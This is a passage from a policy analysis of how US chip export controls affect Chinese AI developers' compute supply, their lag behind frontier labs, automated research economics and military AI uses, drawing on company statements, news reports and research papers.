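Later cases at other companies form a stronger pattern. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers fast enough to meet demand. ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа* reports that Alibaba gave priority to customers who bought its whole range of cloud services over those who only rented chips for simple inference. Wu said that even chips three to five years old were running at full capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Corvino's assumption that only a fifth of China's chips are in use. After Z.ai released GLM-4.7 in December,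 demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous level, according to an article for the Asia Society.

Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today, 2026). eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports his estimate that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%.

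Lin's remark suggests that companies don't simply sacrifice serving to protect training. Alibaba sells cloud services and can't turn away paying customers indefinitely, so a shortage of total compute also leaves less for developing the next model. Lin's ratio is larger than the national ratio, which is between six and twelve, but that is possible when comparing a single laboratory with OpenAI. However, he gave no chip count, and executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

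When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it said throughput would be a problem until Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. It initially charged up to twelve times as much for the larger version, V4-Pro, as for the smaller one, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". A month later it made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent. DeepSeek did not confirm whether more Huawei chips had made this possible, according to a Reuters report cited by Digital Pakistan.

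A company that has to turn users away would not normally cut its price by three quarters. DeepSeek may have had more chips or less demand than it expected, or it may have wanted market share enough to accept a crowded service. In August it began charging half as much in off-peak hours (DeepSeek, 2026). Off-peak discounts move work to times when chips would otherwise be idle, which suggests the remaining shortage was at the daily peak.

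The clearest case is Kimi K3, a model near the frontier. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later, because demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limits of its capacity. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) also reports that many users found it noticeably slower than the top American models.

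American companies ration too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices and limited usage in spring 2026 because demand surged. Rate limits therefore don't prove that export controls are the cause. A fair test would compare how many requests each country's companies can serve before they start rationing, but the companies don't publish those numbers.

More efficient models have also relieved some of the pressure from scarce chips. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. It also needs only 10% of the memory for the *KV cache*, which stores earlier results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. The savings are smaller on short texts. Tencent told investors in November that its agent product WorkBuddy had passed 10 million daily users and was processing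 100 trillion tokens a day. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a Chinese company with efficient models can now serve a very large number of users.

### Open weights as a way to use other people's chips

A developer that publishes its model's parameters does not have to serve every user itself, because others can run the model or sell access to it. Mint gives this as one reason Chinese developers are so committed to open releases. American hosting companies can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek may have trouble buying.

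Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 only through its own service and planned to release the parameters by 27 July, eleven days later. Until then, it had to serve all the demand with its own capacity, and it suspended subscriptions during that period. Once a model's parameters are released, other companies can serve some of the demand, but K3 is hard to host. Its 2.8 trillion parameters alone, at four bits each, would fill the memory of about 18 H100s.

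*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that openness also helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute, because wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

But hosts abroad mostly relieve the shortage for customers abroad. They keep much of the revenue and do not train the developer's next model. Companies also release open models for reasons unrelated to chips, such as winning over programmers who would hesitate to pay an unfamiliar company. So the popularity of open models in China is only weak evidence of a shortage of serving capacity.

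### Distillation as a substitute for computing power

Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs for reinforcement learning, the stage where compute has become most valuable, because a stronger model's worked answers can replace some of the trial and error. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers this the most convincing way that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up. Inventing better algorithms does not obviously favour the company with less compute, and each company can copy the other's published methods.

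How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97% for R1. The gap was larger on hard science questions, at 62% against 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, though probably less than tenfold. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

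The accusations of distillation come from American companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it credits to changes in the model's architecture.

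American companies have since made their models harder to distil, which can lengthen the frontier capability lag even if China's chip supply stays the same. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the formula for converting compute ratios to months implies that losing a threefold efficiency gain would add about five months to the lag. Losing all rented chips would cut Zakaria's total by more than a third, which would add about two months if training runs shrank in proportion. The two-month figure is probably too low, because developers use rented chips heavily for training and some depend on them almost completely. Still, the crackdown on distillation could matter as much to the frontier lag as the November rule. Each also makes the other's effect worse, because a developer that can no longer copy answers needs chips to generate more of its own.

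### November 2026: a partial test

American companies were already tightening their safeguards against distillation when the remote-access rule took effect. Reports of delays followed within days. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, relies on anonymous sources for its main claims. Tencent and Alibaba executives spoke publicly to investors.

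| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date | Two unnamed people |
| Safeguards against distillation caused part of that delay | One of them |
| The rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later | The same person |
| Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute | One unnamed person |
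| Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027 | The same person |
| The rule will probably slow Tencent's next model | Martin Lau, president of Tencent |
| The rule will not substantially hurt Tencent's cloud revenue | James Mitchell, chief strategy officer of Tencent |
| 2027 and 2028 may be the tightest years for computing power in China | Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba |

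GLM-5.5 is the only model in the table that had already missed a date. The rule is very unlikely to have caused that delay, though it could explain a further one. A model due in November would have been well into training before the rule existed, and data centres that already served Chinese customers may continue to do so until February.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation affect post-training, so they slow intermediate releases first. Limits on remote access, he said, affect the large pretraining runs behind flagships. Z.ai's releases don't quite follow this pattern. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, while its flagship, with about 3 trillion parameters, was late. This could mean that Z.ai was already short of compute before the rule. But a flagship also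 needs post-training, and the unnamed source blamed distillation safeguards for part of the delay.

The forecast for Moonshot depends on the company losing all its overseas compute, which had not happened by early December. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would follow in January 2027, so a mid-2027 release would be about six months late. The same person said Moonshot rents its training compute, prefers foreign providers, and could not replace what it stood to lose with capacity in China. A second unnamed person said Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. This person also said Moonshot was now distilling from Google's and Meta's models, which would contradict at least the spirit of its public denials about K3.

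Tencent's statements are better evidence because named executives made them and had no obvious reason to tell investors that the next model would be slow. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* quotes Mitchell saying that Tencent could run its more efficient models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Serving could continue almost as before while training would suffer, which reverses the usual pattern. This makes sense if Chinese chips are good enough for inference but still hard to use in large training runs.

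Later events have undercut company statements about having enough chips, though. Lau said in November 2023 that Tencent had enough to develop its models, and in August 2025 the company said it had enough to train for several years. ServerNews' *Tencent* reports that by October 2026 the company had arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle, which dropped the deal in November.

Alibaba expects the shortage to limit its sales. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* reports that Wu expects cloud revenue to grow 30% to 45% in the next financial year because of the new rule, then return to more than 50% in 2028. He also said that Alibaba might lower its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. This is evidence from a named source that volume is affected, but the forecast covers all cloud services, and investors had been worried about Alibaba's spending for some time.

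Wu also said that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and that it would do most of its training on T-Head chips in 2027 and 2028. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this until the model is released. If the model performs close to American models released at the same time, the rule will have had less effect on the frontier than Tencent expects.

The damage will also be uneven across developers. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and that they get priority for the best Chinese chips. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. If China's lag is measured by its best model, it could therefore stay short while several of the developers the country now relies on fall behind.

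### The argument that the controls backfire

Critics of the controls say that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's gains came from better memory management and synthetic data, and that a policy focused on hardware no longer matches how AI improves. It also points to widespread smuggling. Some industry evidence supports the point about chipmaking. Lau said the November rule would speed up the development of Chinese chips, and Huawei's share of the Chinese AI processor market doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025.

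RAND replies that efficiency improves everywhere. American companies also work hard at it, and they can use whatever DeepSeek publishes while having many more chips. If having less compute produced better research, small start-ups would lead the field. Scarcity may encourage clever designs, but it also limits the experiments that show which designs work.

The reply on efficiency is convincing about the gap between the countries. Chinese engineers probably worked harder on memory and communication than they would have with unlimited H100s, and DeepSeek's V3 and V4 are good evidence of this. But DeepSeek published the methods, so any advantage over American companies was temporary.

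The claim about chipmaking is stronger, because American companies do not gain from a better Huawei chip. The Asia Society article counters that China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, long before the controls, and that its manufacturing remains poor. According to the article, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield. The 2014 start shows that the controls did not create the policy, but they may still have increased demand for Chinese chips. Alibaba, for example, would be unlikely to be moving its flagship to T-Head chips if it could buy Nvidia's freely.

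The controls would have backfired on volume only if the additional Chinese chips outnumbered the foreign chips that companies could not buy. That is far from true today, given how little computing power Huawei produces. It could become true in the 2030s if Chinese memory and lithography improve much faster than Epoch AI expects. Chan expects a wider performance gap in the near term and a Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

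### How much of each lag the controls explain

Efforts to get around the controls are the best evidence that they cause a shortage. Chinese companies pay smugglers, rent chips in Malaysia and Japan, and buy chips that Nvidia has deliberately weakened. They would have little reason to do so if they could buy all the compute they wanted at the market price. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

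But Chinese companies also spend less, which contributes to the gap in volume. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon's cloud business alone spent about $34 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Alibaba already invests more than the cash its business brings in, so it could not match American spending even with free access to chips. For other companies, the controls are partly responsible for low spending, because they can't buy chips that nobody may sell them. Tencent spent more in that one quarter than in all of 2025.

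Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage, because it has in effect kept out the H200s that the US is now willing to license. It did so partly to make China less dependent on American permission. The size of that part of the shortage depends on how many H200s companies would have bought.

Loopholes and weak enforcement, however, have probably narrowed the gap, so the record since 2022 understates what strict controls could do.

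There is therefore strong evidence that the controls caused part of China's compute volume lag. The size of that part is uncertain because nobody has a good estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, and because Beijing's policy and the companies' finances accounted for more of the lag in 2026 than before.

The case is much weaker for the frontier capability lag. China would probably trail by some months even without controls, because followers need time to work out what the leader did and then about three more months for a training run, in Epoch AI's illustrative example. American laboratories also pay more and attract many of the best researchers. Lin's account of customer demand limiting research makes it likely that the controls have added to the lag, but no company record shows by how many months. Lau's warning about Tencent's next model is the best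 direct evidence so far that losing access to chips slows a flagship model, but it is a forecast.

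## Research automation: experiments and economic models of what more compute buys

Justin Lin of Alibaba complained that serving customers left little compute for research. That shortage would matter more if AI systems took over the work of AI researchers, because labs would then need chips to run those systems as well as their experiments.

Compute volume affects automated research in two ways. Inference compute runs the AI researchers, so it limits how many can work at once. Experimental compute tests their ideas, usually by training models, so it limits how many ideas they can try. The frontier capability lag also matters, because the developer's best model determines how good each AI researcher is. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that a leading company would use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

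### A laboratory with a tenth of the compute

Suppose research output *R* depends on labour *L* and experiments *E*:

*R* = (½*E*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Economists call σ the *elasticity of substitution*. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for running fewer experiments with more thought, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra thought soon adds almost nothing unless the laboratory also runs more experiments.

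Suppose the leader has 100 units of labour and 100 of experiments, which gives an output of 100. The follower has a tenth of the compute, and its slightly weaker model makes its researchers 10% less productive.

| Who does the follower's research | Labour | Experiments | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many people as the leader employs | 90 | 10 | 40 | 18 |
| AI researchers | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
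| AI researchers ten times as productive as the leader's | 100 | 10 | 43 | 18 |
| Unlimited AI researchers | Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited | 20 |

When people do the research, a country short of chips can still employ as many researchers as its rival, and the shortage matters less if labour can easily replace compute. Once AI does the research, the supply of labour also depends on chips. The follower then has about a tenth of the leader's labour and compute and produces a tenth of its output, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ). The follower's weaker model accounts for only half a percentage point of the loss.

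A much better model could let the follower catch up with the leader only if substitution were easy. With σ at 2, the follower would match the leader if each of its AI researchers were 28 times as productive as the leader's. With σ at 0.5, the follower's output could never exceed 20, however productive its AI researchers were.

The case with human researchers is generous to Chinese companies. According to Qian, DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

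### How much compute past discoveries needed

A chip shortage would do little harm to research if good ideas needed few experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which are much slower than H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of those still required many chips. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

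Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. A cap of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the chips they already have are probably sufficient.

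The catalogue covers only successes, as reported in the papers that introduced them, so it leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps a large model. It also counts every innovation equally, so the half that fits under the cap may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would have found ways to use less compute.

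Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations used also rose 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a month of computing on those chips. A Chinese company with 280,000 H100-equivalents could run 280 such projects at once if it did nothing else. It would run short only if most projects failed, if promising ideas needed much larger tests, or if training models and serving customers used nearly all its chips.

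### Gains that appear only at large scale

A method that takes little compute to discover may still need a large training run to be useful. According to an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of only about eight.

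They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 implies that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale.

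If this is right, a country limited to small training runs gains less from a new algorithm even if it copies the algorithm immediately. It may also miss good ideas because they look unimpressive in small tests. Chinchilla scaling is a better example of this danger than the Transformer. Earlier researchers got the scaling rule wrong partly because they had experimented on small models, whereas the Transformer was already well ahead in small runs.

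Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, from models of at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. When they varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the multipliers are sensitive to that difference. Ho and colleagues had earlier analysed published models instead of running experiments, and found little sign that new algorithms changed how fast performance improves with scale. Neither study covers the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since 2024.

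Barnett's result and this one are compatible. A Chinese laboratory may have enough chips to invent the next important method, but too few to benefit from it as much as an American laboratory would.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI laboratories. They collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more the laboratories increased compute per researcher in response, the more easily one can presumably replace the other.

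By this reasoning, σ is 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other. But the models also grew, and an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the leading model to show whether an idea will work on it. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. In this estimate σ was −0.10, which reversed the result. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

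| Data or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. The finding of easy substitution therefore depends partly on how one measures the price of compute.

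The estimates based on near-frontier experiments have a more serious weakness. Laboratories do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

The assumption fits poorly with Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which implies that experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as the final training runs. The ratio of one third presumably comes from OpenAI's own figures, which the press reported as $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. But Epoch AI found that the released models could account for only a small part of the $3 billion.

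Changing the ratio from a third to nine would not affect the estimates of σ if the ratio were constant, but it probably isn't. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments shows that it values them highly, but it might still manage with fewer. Whether it could depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. The Chinchilla case suggests that they sometimes predict badly, which makes poor substitution more plausible for the discoveries that matter most at the frontier. The estimates are too weak to show whether substitution is in fact poor.

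### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Better AI models can speed up the research that produces the next models. If this effect is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress will accelerate even with no additional chips or people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as a product of three quantities:

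(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where models gain about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. Each additional point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

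Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They start from Anthropic staff's own estimate that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up the experiments they are waiting for.

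Other self-reported figures suggest the same trend but are also hard to interpret. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start. Anthropic said lines of code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures measure activity rather than discoveries. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

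The finding that the loop is too weak depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

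Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The paper's model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

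Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If that compute is hard to replace, the true chance of acceleration with a fixed stock of chips is lower than 49%.

### When the better model matters more than the chips

Tadepalli's equation can be used to compare the value of a better model with that of more chips. Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, *X* the amount of AI labour and *L* the amount of human labour. Research output is then

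*R* = [α^(1/σ) *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The equation holds until AI labour is spread so thinly across the automated tasks that people have to help with them. From then on, output is *L* + *X*.

Suppose the leader's model can do 50% of the tasks and the follower's can do 45%. Both employ the same number of people, but the leader has ten times as much AI labour. In the table, an output of 1 is what the people could produce without AI, and AI labour is measured in the same unit.

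| AI labour, follower / leader | Follower's output | Follower with the leader's model | Follower with the leader's chips | Leader's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 3.65 | 4.28 |
| 10 / 100 | 3.65 | 4.28 | 4.37 | 5.46 |
| 100 / 1,000 | 4.37 | 5.46 | 4.57 | 5.80 |

In this economic model, a larger chip stock matters most early in automation and again near its end, while a better AI model matters most in between. Early on, AI labour is scarce, and the follower gains almost nothing from a better model because it lacks the chips to use it. Once AI labour is plentiful, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and a model that can take over a few more of them is worth more than having ten times as many chips. If AI could do every task, output would be the sum of human and AI labour, so a leader with 1,000 units of AI labour would produce about ten times as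 much as a follower with 100. Adding experiments to the economic model would increase the value of chips at every stage.

Acceleration alone does not make a lead longer in months. A follower that had the same chips and took the same path six months later would stay six months behind. But the difference in ability would grow. A six-month lead gives a 1.7-fold advantage in algorithmic efficiency if efficiency triples each year, and a 5.5-fold advantage if it grows 30-fold a year.

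A shortage of chips also makes the lag grow when measured in months. In Tadepalli's model, the speed of progress from any given level of technology is proportional to *R*^λ, where *R* is research output and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. A follower with a tenth of the leader's research output at each level would take 10^λ times as long to make the same advance by itself. It would take ten times as long if λ is 1 and about three times as long if λ is 0.5.

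A lead of a few months would therefore compound only if the feedback were strong and the leader had enough chips to use its better model. Even then, the acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training has two parts that use substantial compute and AI can improve only one of them. If each part initially uses half of the compute, eliminating one entirely would only double efficiency. Efficiency usually triples each year, so doubling it equals less than eight months of progress, and followers could catch up once the acceleration ended.

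More chips also help the leader even without automated research, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A Chinese developer whose sales grew as fast could not freely spend the money on Nvidia's best chips.

### Could the follower copy the results?

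If the return to research is 1, a developer that always puts in a tenth of the leader's effort and copies nothing ends up with algorithms about a tenth as efficient. If it also has a tenth of the leader's training compute, its effective compute is a hundredth of the leader's. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that is a lag of about 20 months, compared with the six to seven measured for Chinese models. The formula has overestimated lags before, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers get much of their progress from others.

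Past cases show that copying can be quick. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less compute.

But companies that know what works still need to run experiments. Even MiniMax may not be an exception. Its larger share for final runs suggested that it skips some experiments, but that share drops to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, when Denain and Wu leave out the company's video models.

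Copied methods may also work less well on fewer chips. To illustrate an extreme case of the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If the leader has 100 of each, its capability is 10,000. A follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute has a capability of 100, compared with 1,000 under the usual assumption that capability equals *A* × *T*. The true penalty is probably somewhere in between. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If so, a country with fewer chips could look for methods that suit smaller runs.

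The follower's position would worsen most if leaders kept their best models for their own research. The follower could not distil those models or study them for clues about what had worked. It would depend on publications, conversations between researchers, staff who change employers, and theft. Epoch AI expects the research gains from running more copies of the best models to become much larger within a few years, and thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

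## Military use: procurement records, operational needs and studies of adoption

The US government justifies its chip controls largely by what an adversary's armed forces could do with advanced AI. The possible uses need very different amounts of computing. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on an onboard chip, while an agency using a large model to analyse every image from a million cameras may need a data centre. For a few tasks, especially finding software flaws before anyone fixes them, having the best model first may matter more than having many chips.

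### What each use demands

| Military use | Computing needed | Value of more chips | Value of a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance | A small model on the drone | Low | Low, because the model must fit on board |
| Translation, sorting images | A few servers per unit | Low | Moderate |
| Intelligence processing | Many copies running day and night | High | Moderate |
| Large simulations | Depends on the number and length of scenarios | High | Moderate |
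| Sustained cyber operations | Many AI agents working for weeks | High | High |
| Finding software flaws before others repair them | Many long attempts | Moderate | Possibly decisive |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Bresnick (2026) makes a similar distinction in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. He thinks combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced chips, but many image-recognition tasks do not. He therefore doubts that stricter controls would hold back every kind of Chinese military AI.

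Drone guidance depends least on data centres. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk, Scharre said that people still flew most drones in Ukraine by remote control, so those drones were useless without a communications link. To finish its mission after the enemy jams the link, a drone needs a model small enough to run on board. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that experts at a Chinese army academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought a more compact model was better suited to such vehicles but reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

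The computing power a simulation needs depends on how much text the model writes for each scenario. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim that October in an investigation carried by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, but could not verify it. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens per scenario, it produced about 208,000 tokens a second. In the test that Epoch AI cites, one Nvidia chip produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software, so the work would need between 23 and 109 such chips. A reasoning model that wrote 100,000 tokens per scenario would need a hundred times as many chips to finish as quickly.

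### A serving calculation for one million cameras

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe a request from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for a security system with over 1,000 cameras. To see what a high-volume use might need, suppose that:

- the PLA installs such a system at 1,000 sites, for a total of one million cameras;
- each camera sends one image a second to a language model that can read images;
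- each image takes up 1,000 tokens, and the model writes a 50-token description;
- the model has 32 billion parameters and needs two operations per parameter for each token;
- an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and reaches 40% of it when reading and 10% when writing.

Reading an image then takes 6.4 × 10^13 operations, or 0.16 seconds of an H100's time. Writing the description takes another 0.032 seconds. Processing one million images a second would require about 192,000 H100s, or 7% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria estimates China can use.

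The total depends heavily on these assumptions. Processing one image per camera every ten seconds would cut it to about 19,000 chips. Replacing the language model with a conventional vision network, which can only detect people and vehicles, would cut it much further. If that network needed 10^11 operations per image and also ran at 40% of peak speed, 250 H100s could handle all one million cameras.

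A practical design would screen every image with the small network and send perhaps 1% to the large model, which would take about 2,200 chips. But anything the small network missed would never reach the large model. An army with more chips could run the large model on more images, so a compute shortage might make an army's intelligence less thorough without stopping the work.

### What Chinese military units have asked for

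The largest public studies of Chinese military AI purchases come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and concluded that AI was still a small part of military purchasing. The newer study by Probasco and colleagues covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They found these using keywords and a language model, then read many of them by hand. Comparing the two counts wouldn't measure growth, because the earlier study counted contracts rather than requests.

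PLA units wanted systems to predict political unrest from news and social media, to map the ocean and its background noise, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Some requests concerned facial recognition, deepfakes or tracking at least 350 vehicles in real time. The ocean projects involved so much data that units also asked for storage and computing. None of the purchases was for a major weapons system. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months away, so Probasco and colleagues think many of the purchases were trials.

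CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 winning organisations in 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of these organisations, 338 had won at least twice. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading winners. According to the Jamestown Foundation, however, private companies won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

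DeepSeek was by far the most prominent model developer in the 2025 tenders that Reuters reviewed. A dozen tenders indicated use of its models, and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents calling for tools based on DeepSeek's models within six months. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement site, which posts around 25,000 a day.

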